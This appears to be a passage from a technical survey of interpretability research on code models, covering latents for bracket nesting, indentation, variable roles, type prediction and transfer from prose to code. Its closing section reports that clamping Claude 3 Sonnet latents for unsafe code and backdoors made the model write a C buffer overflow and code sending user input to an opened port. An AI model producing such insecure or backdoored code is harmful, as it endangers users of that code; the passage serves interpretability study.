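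Stability tests use edits that preserve meaning, and a latent that fires on every token would pass them all, so edits that change meaning are also needed. Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role, then checked whether the original scored higher than the edited version. Probes on the activations ranked 81.3% to 87.7% of the pairs correctly, depending on the model. Single latents ranked only 62.2% to 71.3% correctly, below the character-only classifier's 75.0%.

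A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct decision at a fixed threshold. The same probes still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role they had lost, because the scores fell after the edit but usually stayed above the threshold. A test of a latent on edited code should therefore report both how often its activation moves in the right direction and how often it crosses the threshold.

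## Features that follow syntax: brackets, indentation and nesting

It helps to know which syntactic facts a model needs to write valid code before searching a dictionary for latents that follow syntax. For example, the model might have to continue a Python file that breaks off in the middle of a line.

```
def load(path):
    for line in open(path):
        rows = [parse(line, sep="
```

What may come next depends on four things that are still open.

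| Still open | Here | Effect on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | `"` | Brackets and colons are ordinary characters until the next `"` |
| Brackets | `[`, then `(` | `)` has to come before `]` |
| Indentation | 8 spaces | The next statement may start after 0, 4 or 8 spaces |
| Enclosing blocks | a loop inside a function | `break` and `return` are both allowed |

A parser keeps such information in a stack, a list from which it removes the newest item first. A transformer has no built-in stack, so it has to get the same result using attention and its residual stream.

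### Why two kinds of bracket need a stack

The standard test case is Dyck-2, the set of all correctly matched sequences of two kinds of bracket. It contains `([])()` but not `([)]`, which has the right number of each bracket in the wrong order.

A program can check whether brackets of one kind are balanced by keeping a single count. It adds 1 for every opening bracket, subtracts 1 for every closing one, and accepts the sequence if the count never falls below 0 and ends at 0. Two such counts are not enough for Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, because the program must also track the order of the open brackets. Both `([` and `[(` leave one round and one square bracket open, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after `([` and `)` after `[(`. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n open brackets, all with the same depth n.

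A model can match brackets using attention instead of a stack if it also represents nesting depth. After `([]`, the depth is 1, and the next bracket to close is the most recent one that raised the depth to 1, which is `(`. An attention head can find this bracket by comparing the current depth with the depth at earlier opening brackets, then copy its type. A dictionary trained on a model that works this way should contain latents for depth and for the type of the innermost open bracket.

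### Latents in models of formal grammars

In 2024, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* tested whether SAEs find such latents in models trained only on an artificial grammar, where the variables behind the text are known exactly. The languages were a toy English with six parts of speech, Dyck-2, and Expr, which consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. Following Expr's syntax requires only a count of the expressions still missing. The count starts at 1, an operator with n operands adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. For "plus, minus, 3, 5", where minus takes one operand, the count goes from 1 to 2, 2, 1 and 0.

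The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional vectors on each grammar, and over 99% of the strings each model generated were valid. They trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer, with either ReLU and an L1 penalty or TopK. The Dyck-2 latents correlated well with their handwritten rules.

| Rule for a Dyck-2 latent | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No open bracket of the first kind | 0.925 |
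| No open bracket of the second kind | 0.814 |
| Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Any bracket at depth 0, or the first opening bracket or any closing bracket at depth 1 | 0.912 |

For other latents, activation at an opening bracket determined activation at the matching closing bracket, usually at low nesting depths. In toy English, latents for verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions had correlations between 0.932 and 0.999.

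The SAEs found variables related to a stack, though not exactly the ones a textbook describes. The last rule in the table would have been hard to guess beforehand. All four latents came from an SAE that allowed 128 active latents per token. The activation has only 128 dimensions, so this representation is much less sparse than the ones researchers use for large models.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAE. They replaced the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model generate text and counted the valid strings. The table gives averages over several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

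| SAE | Dyck-2 | Expr | Toy English |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, no normalisation | 0.01% | 33.31% | 0.29% |
| TopK, no normalisation | 49.27% | 99.88% | 92.46% |
| TopK, inputs rescaled | 50.02% | 99.76% | 80.79% |
| TopK, inputs and decoder rescaled | 3.48% | 69.14% | 50.12% |
| TopK, inputs and reconstructions rescaled | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.37% |

Many papers mention rescaling only in an appendix, but here it could determine whether the model still produced valid text. The better SAEs did worse on Dyck-2 than on the other two grammars, perhaps because the order of open brackets takes more information to represent than a counter or a part of speech. Individual SAEs may have done much better than these averages.

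### Whether changing the latents changes the output

The researchers also clamped latents while the model generated text. One Expr latent fires when exactly one expression is missing. In all four examples they list, the model generated exactly the number of missing expressions (1, 2, 4 or 8), whether they clamped this latent to its maximum, to zero or to minus its maximum. If the latent controlled the counter, holding it at its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression. Clamping the adjective latent in toy English had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences. These tests concentrated on Expr and toy English, so they don't settle whether the depth latent affects brackets.

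The model may still have a counter despite the null result for one latent, because other latents may carry the same information or the second layer may recompute it from earlier tokens. The clamped values also stayed within the latent's normal range, while Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results. Still, a correlation of 0.972 with a grammatical variable was not enough to predict what the latent would do.

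To get latents with more influence, the researchers added a term to the SAE's training loss:

‖g(tz₁ + (1 − t)z₂) − [t g(z₁) + (1 − t) g(z₂)]‖²

Here g is the rest of the model, from latents to output scores, z₁ and z₂ are the latents at two similar tokens in the same string, and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is small if mixing the latents mixes the outputs in the same proportion. With this term, clamping latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs shifted the output in the expected way, for example from adjectives towards nouns, but the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the shift became large.

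The new term produced no such latents for Dyck-2 or Expr. The researchers attribute this to the term favouring latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. In their toy English, a noun always follows an adjective, so the model can predict the noun from the adjective alone. But the next closing bracket depends on earlier tokens, and the model has to find those through attention, which is far from linear. If the researchers are right, this method will help least with nesting, the part of code syntax where it is most needed.

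### Later SAE designs

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traced such differences between SAEs to assumptions about geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can't isolate a property unless a flat boundary separates that property from the rest. TopK has more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents for every token, even though some properties take up more dimensions than others.

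Their own design, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in the same space as the activation, and measures the distance to it:

z = sparsemax(s), where sᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a model represents depth as a position on a straight line, with λ = 1 and prototypes at depths 1, 3 and 5. At depth 3 the scores are −4, 0 and −4, and only the middle latent fires. At depth 2 they are −1, −1 and −9, so the first two latents fire at 0.5 each. The middle latent therefore covers depths 2 to 4. A ReLU latent on the same line could fire only at all depths above some threshold or at all depths below it.

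On the toy English grammar, the best SpaDE latent for each part of speech had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues did not test SpaDE on Dyck-2, and their experiments used mutually exclusive categories, such as the parts of speech in this grammar. SpaDE may suit code less well, because a token of code lies inside many syntax nodes at once and SpaDE's latent activations must sum to 1.

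### Depth and column position are quantities

The Dyck-2 latent for depths of 11 or more divides the possible depths into two ranges. Latents in larger models can divide a number's possible values into many narrower ranges, even with an ordinary encoder, if the model arranges those values along a curve. Suppose a model places depth d at an angle of 30d degrees on a circle of radius 1. A latent that points at depth 3 then scores 1 at depth 3, 0.87 at depths 2 and 4, and 0.5 at depths 1 and 5. With a threshold of 0.8, it fires only at depths 2 to 4, because the threshold acts as a flat boundary that cuts off the arc containing those depths.

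Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this kind of arrangement in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, using prose they had rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. To break a line correctly, the model has to count the characters since the last break, even though its input is a series of tokens whose lengths are not given.

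In a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, ten of the 10 million latents tracked the number of characters so far in the line. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges grew wider further along the line. Usually two were active at a time. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lay close to a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space that captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents marked points along this curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents represented the points in between.

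The curve keeps the vectors for 150 counts similar in length while keeping neighbouring counts distinct. On a straight line, the counts would either lie too close together to tell apart or need vectors of very different lengths. The curve also lets an attention head detect that the end of the line is near, by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width.

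Unlike the Expr latent, this representation clearly affected the output. Removing the six dimensions harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, and substituting a different count changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues altered the whole six-dimensional space in these tests. Clamping one of the ten latents would have left its neighbours in place, which is another reason to be cautious about null results from single latents.

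The study also shows how hard such latents are to name. Judging from their activating examples, dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their differences became clear only on text with controlled line lengths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, compares latents for position with their automatic labels and finds that the labels can fail. A parser score can also mislead, since a latent for depths 2 to 4 has poor precision as a detector of depth 3 even though it follows depth well. Plotting the latent's average activation against depth, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, would show the relationship.

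Indentation may require less counting than bracket depth, because many tokenisers merge the spaces at the start of a line and the model can often read the indentation from one token. Only a few values are common, such as 4, 8 and 12 spaces, and a dictionary might give each its own latent. Published tests of this on code seem to be lacking. A test would have to separate the number of spaces from block depth, since the two increase together within a file. A line one block deep in a file with four-space indentation starts with the same number of spaces as a line two blocks deep in a file with two-space indentation. A latent for spaces should activate equally on both lines, whereas a latent for block depth should not.

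In the line-break study, some attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to `@@`, which marks the start of a section in a git diff (a listing of changes to files). Inserting `@@` into a prose sentence drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that severely disrupted the prediction were related to code or delimiters, such as `}}` and `||`.

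### When a general latent goes silent

Syntax is also hierarchical. In Python, `for`, `if`, `while` and `with` statements are all compound statements, meaning they contain a block. A flat list of latents doesn't represent that one category includes another, and the sparsity penalty favors distorting the latent for the broader category.

Suppose a model represents the header of any compound statement by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the statement is a `for` loop. An `if` header then has the activation (1, 0) and a `for` header has (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each direction uses both latents to reconstruct a `for` header. A dictionary with latents for (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs both headers equally well, with only one latent active for each.

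| Dictionary | Directions | Latents active on `if` | Latents active on `for` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | general | general and specific |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | general | specific only |

In the absorbed dictionary, the specific latent contains the general direction as well as its own. The encoder keeps the general latent inactive on `for` by projecting onto (1, −1), which gives a score of 1 for `if` and 0 for `for`. If 30% of headers belong to `for` loops, this lowers the average number of active latents per header from 1.3 to 1.

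This is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* describes for latents that recognise the first letter of a word. Unlike in feature splitting, the general latent is still there and seems to work, but it doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover. In the example, it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7 for compound statements, and a reader couldn't tell from its strongest examples that it misses `for`.

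Absorption does not worsen reconstruction when the specific category always implies the general one. Grammars contain many such implications, so absorption may be common in code dictionaries, although nobody seems to have measured it on syntax trees. It would also make the test of rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop misleading, because the general latent would start firing even though the statement was already compound. When a latent is scored against node types, two signs can reveal absorption: the latent's misses belong mostly to one subtype, and the other latent that fires there has a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.71 in the example). Switching off a general latent to steer the model also has no effect where that latent is already inactive.

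Hindupur and colleagues list hierarchical categories among the properties that flat boundaries may fail to separate. The parts of speech in their toy English had no hierarchy, so their results don't show whether SpaDE would avoid absorption.

### Models trained on ordinary text

There is less evidence on syntax latents in models trained on ordinary text. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a small study of GPT-2 Small, used existing dictionaries of 24,576 latents at four layers. Its author wrote ten texts in each of seven categories, including Python, mathematics and web addresses, and looked for latents that fired strongly on one category and rarely on the others. The Python latent fired mainly on `):` at the end of function and class headers, on closing brackets, and on `for`, `in` and `if` in comprehensions. It also fired on mathematical expressions with brackets, so it seems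 to follow punctuation and keywords that are common in Python rather than Python itself.

This is weak evidence. The author chose and scored the latents on the same 70 texts, and the latent may also respond to the merged token `):` rather than to the end of a header. An automatic filter on the forum LessWrong rejected the post under a rule against writing that relies on language models. The post is more useful for showing the effect of averaging before encoding. This mistake and the inclusion of padding tokens at first hid almost all the specialised latents, and correcting both revealed one for every category at every layer.

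Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied attention heads rather than autoencoder features, using a two-layer attention-only model trained on part of the Pile. They switched off one head at a time and looked at which predictions suffered most. Two heads, one in each layer, helped match brackets through skip patterns, in which an earlier opening bracket makes a closing one more likely even with other tokens in between. These patterns cover common cases but don't track nesting as a stack would. Another head, which continues sequences that have occurred before, was more involved than a similar head when the sequence contained punctuation and special characters.

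### Circuits traced without an SAE

An SAE tries to untangle a model after training, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to be less tangled in the first place. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron has only a few connections. The models learned from Python code that GPT-4 models had generated, and most had eight layers.

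The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as `in` after the variable in a `for` header or a colon after the condition in a `while` header. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of at most 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the model relies on them.

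The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quote. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the quote type. Near the end of the string, an attention head finds the token that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing quote. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses rules to describe individual input weights of such neurons, for example that the token lies inside a double-quoted string.

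The bracket circuit predicts whether a list closes with `]` or `]]`. One attention channel detects each `[`, and its head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts `]]` if the average is above a threshold. This method can predict the wrong bracket.

| Text so far | `[` tokens | All tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
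| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then got the model to make them. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar shortcut.

The model therefore closes most lists correctly without a stack, or even a true count of open brackets. An SAE trained on it might well have a latent that matches the parser's nesting depth on short lists but actually tracks the density of opening brackets. Tests of depth latents in any code model should vary the length of the text and put stray brackets in comments and strings. The task also has only one kind of bracket, so it doesn't show how a model would keep two kinds in order. Another of the 20 tasks is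 to tell whether the code is inside a list or a dictionary, but it is not among the three whose circuits the researchers traced by hand.

The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the quote circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. These circuits are still small compared with earlier ones built from SAE latents, which Gao and colleagues note needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, although those explained dense models and other tasks.

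Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

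They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before each attention or neuron block. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the circuit behind each latent can be traced. In one test, a four-layer dense model processed a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model, whose probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. The same method raised the probability of a colon after `return True`, where a line break belongs, but less steeply.

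## Features that follow meaning: variables, types and what a function does

The two functions below differ only in their names and a single variable, and their syntax trees have the same shape.

```
def f(xs):
    r = 0
    for x in xs:
        r = r + x
    return r

def g(xs):
    r = 0
    for x in xs:
        r = x + x
    return r
```

For the list [1, 5, 2], `f` returns 8, the sum of the list, and `g` returns 4, twice the last element. A latent that follows syntax should fire equally on both. A third function with the body `return sum(xs)` has different syntax from `f` but computes the same result, so a latent for summing a list should fire on both of these but not on `g`.

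In ordinary code, a latent for the name `total` or the symbol `+` would usually look like a latent for summing, because programmers tend to call a running sum `total` and loops that contain `+` usually add something up. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing them on edited code, as with latents for syntax.

### A latent for errors in code

Two early candidates for features that follow meaning come from Templeton and colleagues' 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both are in their dictionary of about a million latents for the model's middle layer. For the first, they gave the model a short Python function that adds two arguments, with one variable misspelled as `rihgt`. One latent fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. They then tried other texts to rule out narrower explanations.

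| Test text | Latent | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | fires | errors in Python only |
| Misspelled words in English prose | silent | typos in general |
| Division by zero, or invalid input to a function | fires | typos in code only |

They concluded that the latent represents many kinds of coding error, though not necessarily all, and suspected that many other latents represent specific kinds.

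Clamping the latent also changed what the model wrote. Holding it at a high value on code without a bug made the model continue with an invented error message. Holding it at a large negative value on code with a bug made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When the latent was still negative and the prompt ended with `>>>`, which Python displays when it is ready for a new line of input, the model rewrote the code without the bug. This last result depended on the details of the prompt.

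Words about failure could explain some of the latent's strongest examples, such as the names `thisFunctionCrashes` and `notAValidPythonModule`, but not `rihgt` or the Scheme-like expression `(/ 1 0)`. The latent might instead respond to text that people usually post together with an error message. Clamping doesn't rule this out, because clamping such a latent would also make an error message more likely. A stricter control would use the spelling `rihgt` in the parameter list as well. The program would then contain the same odd string but run correctly, so a latent for errors should not activate.

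The negative clamping is also hard to interpret, because the ReLU encoder never gives a latent a negative value. Most of the errors described would crash the program. A latent for crashes would not activate on a function that multiplies where it should add, because that function runs without an error.

### A latent for functions that add

The second latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, and at the end of any function definition that implements addition. Templeton and colleagues found that it fired on the name `bar` when the program defined `bar` as addition but not as multiplication, so the name alone can't explain the result.

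They went on to test names that merely refer to such a function. This made-up program has the same form:

```
def foo(a, b):
    return a + b
def goo(a, b):
    return a * b
def bar(a, b):
    return foo(a, b)
bar(3, 4)
```

The last line returns 7, or 12 if `bar` calls `goo` instead. The latent fired on `bar` when it called the addition function but not when it called the multiplication function. A program like this one contains both `+` and `*` either way, so a latent that only responded to nearby symbols would not distinguish the two versions. To tell them apart, the model has to connect `bar` to `foo`, and `foo` to the plus sign.

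The latent also seems to take part in the computation. When the researchers asked the model to execute code with an addition function, the latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer. When they clamped it while the model processed code without addition, the model answered as if it had to add.

This is better evidence of meaning than most labels have, but it consists of a few chosen examples, with no count of how often the latent misses an addition or fires without one. The latent may also carry the symbol `+` from the definition to the call without representing arithmetic. It would help to test the latent on Python code that joins strings with `+`, which involves no arithmetic, and on `a - (-b)`, which adds two numbers without a plus sign.

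### Variable roles

Vasson and colleagues ran a much larger test of meaning by asking what each variable does in its program. They sorted variables into eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi introduced in 2002 in research on the psychology of programming, so the roles were not designed to suit language models. Six of the roles are easy to confuse from the form of the code alone.

| Role | What the variable does | Typical update |
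|---|---|---|
| Stepper | follows a sequence that is predictable from the start | `i += 1` |
| Gatherer | accumulates values from the data | `total += x` |
| Most-wanted holder | keeps the best value so far | `if x > best: best = x` |
| Most-recent holder | keeps the latest value | `last = read()` |
| One-way flag | switches between two values at most once | `seen = True` |
| Follower | keeps an earlier value of another variable | `prev = node` |

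A variable's role can depend on the value used to update it, not just on the update operator. In one example, `x += step` makes `x` a stepper because `step` is fixed. Changing the line to `x += step + abs(dy)`, where `dy` depends on the data, makes `x` a gatherer.

The labelling rules search a graph that a program called Joern builds from the code. The rule for a most-wanted holder, for example, looks for a comparison that decides whether a new value replaces the current one. The rules assigned a role to about 1.7 million of 3.5 million variables, and three quarters of the labels were for variables that never change after they receive a value. Reliability varied widely by role, with an F1 score against a person's labels of 0.95 for most-wanted holders and 0.55 for most-recent holders.

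The researchers used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, at four layers of each model (8, 16, 21 and 27 in Llama). They averaged the results over the four layers, so the main figures don't show which layer makes roles easiest to read. To read a variable's role after the statement that determines it, they inserted a new reference to the variable there, such as `print(x)`, and took the activation at that reference.

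The first column of results below compares variables that have a role with similar variables that don't. The second compares programs with edited versions in which the variable has lost its role.

| Predictor | AUROC, similar variables | Original ranked above its edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.906 to 0.913 | 81% to 88% |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.857 to 0.881 | 74% to 78% |
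| Probe on 64 latents | 0.853 to 0.878 | 72% to 75% |
| Best single latent | 0.722 to 0.782 | 62% to 71% |
| Characters of the preceding code | 0.740, on a smaller sample | 75% |

The edits leave most names and symbols in place, so they are unlikely to explain why probes on the activations beat the character-only classifier. Probes on the reconstruction did only about as well as that classifier. The dictionaries therefore keep most of the information that identifies a role in ordinary code but lose much of the information that would show the role has changed.

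Single latents show the same weakness. For three roles, the researchers report how well a selected latent from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B separated variables with the role from similar variables and from edited ones. The score for edited variables compares all the original programs with all the edited programs, rather than each original with its own edit.

| Role | Automatic label | AUROC, similar variables | AUROC, edited programs |
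|---|---|---|---|
| Most-wanted holder | "highest or lowest extremes" | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| One-way flag | "boolean data types" | 0.949 | 0.354 |
| Stepper | "loop variables and iterators" | 0.764 | 0.536 |

On edited programs, the first and third latents score close to chance, and the second scores below 0.5. Their labels suggest why. The first latent also fires on prose about the lowest fares, so it probably responds to the topic of extremes, which usually accompanies a most-wanted holder. The second may score below chance because a flag edited so that it can switch back is still surrounded by Boolean values, perhaps more than before.

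Vasson and colleagues also changed the latents while Gemma models solved short Python problems. To remove a latent with direction d, scaled to length 1, they replaced every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

so that no layer could write along d. In Gemma 3 12B, this removed the role from the program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Removing random latents from the same layer was the essential control. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent for most-wanted holders eliminated the role from every eligible program, but so did removing one of the random latents. Across the three Gemma models, the rate of changed roles with passing tests was only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points higher than for random latents, which could be chance.

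Adding a direction had weaker effects. For five representative latents in Gemma 2 2B, the missing role appeared in at most 19% of programs. Among programs that still parsed, adding the stepper direction raised the share that call `range` by 20 percentage points. The latent thus seems to promote code that often accompanies a stepper more than it promotes the role itself.

### Steering predictions of types

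A variable's type is another part of a program's meaning. Type annotations are optional in Python and TypeScript, so a model can help by filling in missing ones:

```
def shout(msg: ___):
    return msg.upper() + "!"
```

The answer is `str`, Python's type for text. A model could infer this from the call to `upper`, or guess it from the name `msg`.

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, took real programs for which a model predicted the right type, then renamed variables and types or deleted other annotations until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model made up. Names clearly influence the predictions, but the model may also have a better method of predicting types that isn't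 used on the edited code.

To test this, they calculated a steering vector without an SAE:

v = (1/n) Σ [A(pᵢ) − A(qᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is an original program, qᵢ is its edited version, and A is the activation at the last token before the answer. They added v to the activations for other edited programs, all of which the model got wrong without steering. An earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), reports the share of predictions that steering corrected in StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model.

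| Edit | Tested on | Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | Python | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Rename types | TypeScript | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Remove annotations | Python | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Remove annotations | TypeScript | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Rename variables | Python | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Rename variables | TypeScript | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
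| All edits | Python | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| All edits | TypeScript | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

A direction found in Python also works in TypeScript, and vice versa, but how well it works depends on how the code was edited. When types were renamed, a vector from the other language worked about as well as one from the same language. When variables were renamed, the Python vector corrected fewer TypeScript predictions than a random vector did, so those results are not evidence of a shared direction.

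The 2025 version extends the work to five models, including the general-purpose model Llama 3.2 3B. Steering worked best in the later middle layers and when applied to five adjacent layers. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edit, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the predictions. Putting two solved examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits fail to activate it but steering does. In support of this, the vector v is the same for every program, although the right answers vary. They also limited how often any type could occur, so v cannot simply push the model towards a common answer. The information about the right type must therefore come from the program.

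That information could still include names. The vector is the average difference between normal code and code with names such as `__tmp0`, so it may mainly signal to the later layers that the code is normal. The model might then go back to predicting types from the names that the edits left unchanged. Transfer between languages doesn't rule this out, because programs in both languages received the same kinds of edit. A better control would be to steer the model on programs with no informative names, where only the operations on a variable reveal its type.

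Another reason some edits scored low is that the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the original annotation, even though a vaguer type such as `any` can also pass the type checker. Steering corrected a smaller share of a model's original mistakes when more of those mistakes already passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). The vector helps a model avoid type errors but does not make its answers more precise.

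### Dependencies between lines

Types and roles depend on links between lines, such as the link from a call to the definition of its function. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sequences*, built a dictionary for such links into a new model, CoDE. It replaces positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token is in the sequence.

The first two layers let tokens attend only to their own line. From the fourth layer on, the model takes the activation x at the line break before each line and computes

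c = ReLU(Ex + b), d = Dc

It then adds d to every token of the line that follows. These are the equations of an SAE, but the model learns E and D together with its other weights, by minimising next-token prediction error plus a sparsity penalty on c. Nothing requires d to resemble x, so this is not an autoencoder in the usual sense. Its latents are part of the model's design and do not explain an existing model.

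The design made a small model much better at using distant code. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 512 tokens and compared it with six models that handle position in other ways. It averaged 99% accuracy at copying specified parts of the context, while the best alternative reached 25%. At counting operations after a given starting point, it averaged 99% and the best alternative averaged 58%. The gain in retrieving context hardly carried over to writing whole functions. The model wrote correct programs for only 2.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, compared with 2.5% for the best alternative.

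These comparisons test the whole design and say little about what each latent represents. For that, the researchers had a language model label the latents, and they examined the attention between lines. If two tokens have activations xᵢ and xⱼ and their lines have encodings dᵢ and dⱼ, the raw attention score is

(xᵢ + dᵢ)ᵀM(xⱼ + dⱼ)

where M is a matrix of learned weights. The part dᵢᵀMdⱼ depends only on the lines' encodings. It was high between latents labelled as import statements and latents labelled as function calls, which fits the way programs use imported code.

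Surface patterns could also produce this result. Import statements contain a fixed keyword and function calls have brackets, so the model may have learned only that one kind of line tends to matter for the other. Each line's encoding is taken from the line break before it, before the model has read the name of the function the line calls. The encoding can reflect what kind of line is likely to come next, but it can't identify the import that line will need unless the earlier code makes it clear. A direct test would use a file with two imports and a call to one of them, then change the call to use the other. The total attention score should move to the other import. If dᵢᵀMdⱼ stays the same, the link depends on the names in the tokens and not on the dictionary.

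## From prose to code: which features carry over

The "highest or lowest extremes" latent that Vasson and colleagues tested seems to carry over from prose to code, since it fires on both. But in code it seems to respond more to the topic of extremes than to what a variable does.

### Three meanings of "carry over"

The claim that a feature carries over can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

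| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing: the same latent fires on a concept in prose and in code | Compare texts with and without the concept, separately for prose and code | The latent separates the prose texts but not the programs |
| Label: a description written from prose examples is also true of code | Use the label to predict where the latent fires in new code | Predictions are much worse for code than for new prose |
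| Steering: the latent has the same effect on both | Add its direction while the model writes prose, then while it writes code | The prose changes in the expected way but the programs don't |

The firing test also needs texts without the concept. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of prose passages about security flaws and 10% of other passages. In code, it fires on 85% of insecure programs and 80% of secure ones. It fires on insecure code almost as often as on prose about insecurity, but the gap between texts with and without the concept drops from 80 percentage points in prose to 5 in code.

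A latent can pass one test of whether it carries over to code and fail another. If it fires on security flaws in both prose and code but also on every pointer in C, the label "security flaws" is wrong for code. Even if the label is accurate, steering with the latent may not affect the code a model writes, because the later layers may use a different direction when the model writes programs.

### Latents for security flaws and backdoors

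The best-known candidates for features that carry over from prose to code come from the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a latent for unsafe code, Templeton and colleagues trained a linear classifier on latent activations for a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. They found a latent in the million-latent dictionary that fires on security flaws, and they cite such flaws as an idea that a single latent covers in both actual code and abstract discussion. A latent in their largest dictionary fires on discussions of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system.

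Both latents also fire on images, although the researchers trained the dictionaries on text alone. The latent for unsafe code fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor latent fires on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery that conceals a USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what somebody types. A photograph of a hidden camera contains no word such as "backdoor", so a shared word can't explain why the latent fires on it, and this makes the images better evidence of a shared concept than more prose would be. The images also suggest that the concepts are broader than their names, since the unsafe-code latent fires on people deliberately bypassing security as well as on security flaws in code, most of which are accidental.

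Steering had matching effects on code. When the researchers clamped the unsafe-code latent to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a C program with a buffer overflow, which it didn't do otherwise. The program reserved as many bytes as `strlen` returned, but `strlen` doesn't count the character that ends a string, and `strcpy` copies it, so the program wrote one byte too many. It also failed to free memory. The overflow came only from a missing `+ 1`, so the latent did more than promote words about security.

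Clamping the backdoor latent gave a more mixed result. The model wrote code that opened a port and sent user input to it, but it also added helpful comments and names such as `socket_backdoor`, which a real attacker would avoid. The latent seems to have promoted the word "backdoor" along with the behaviour.

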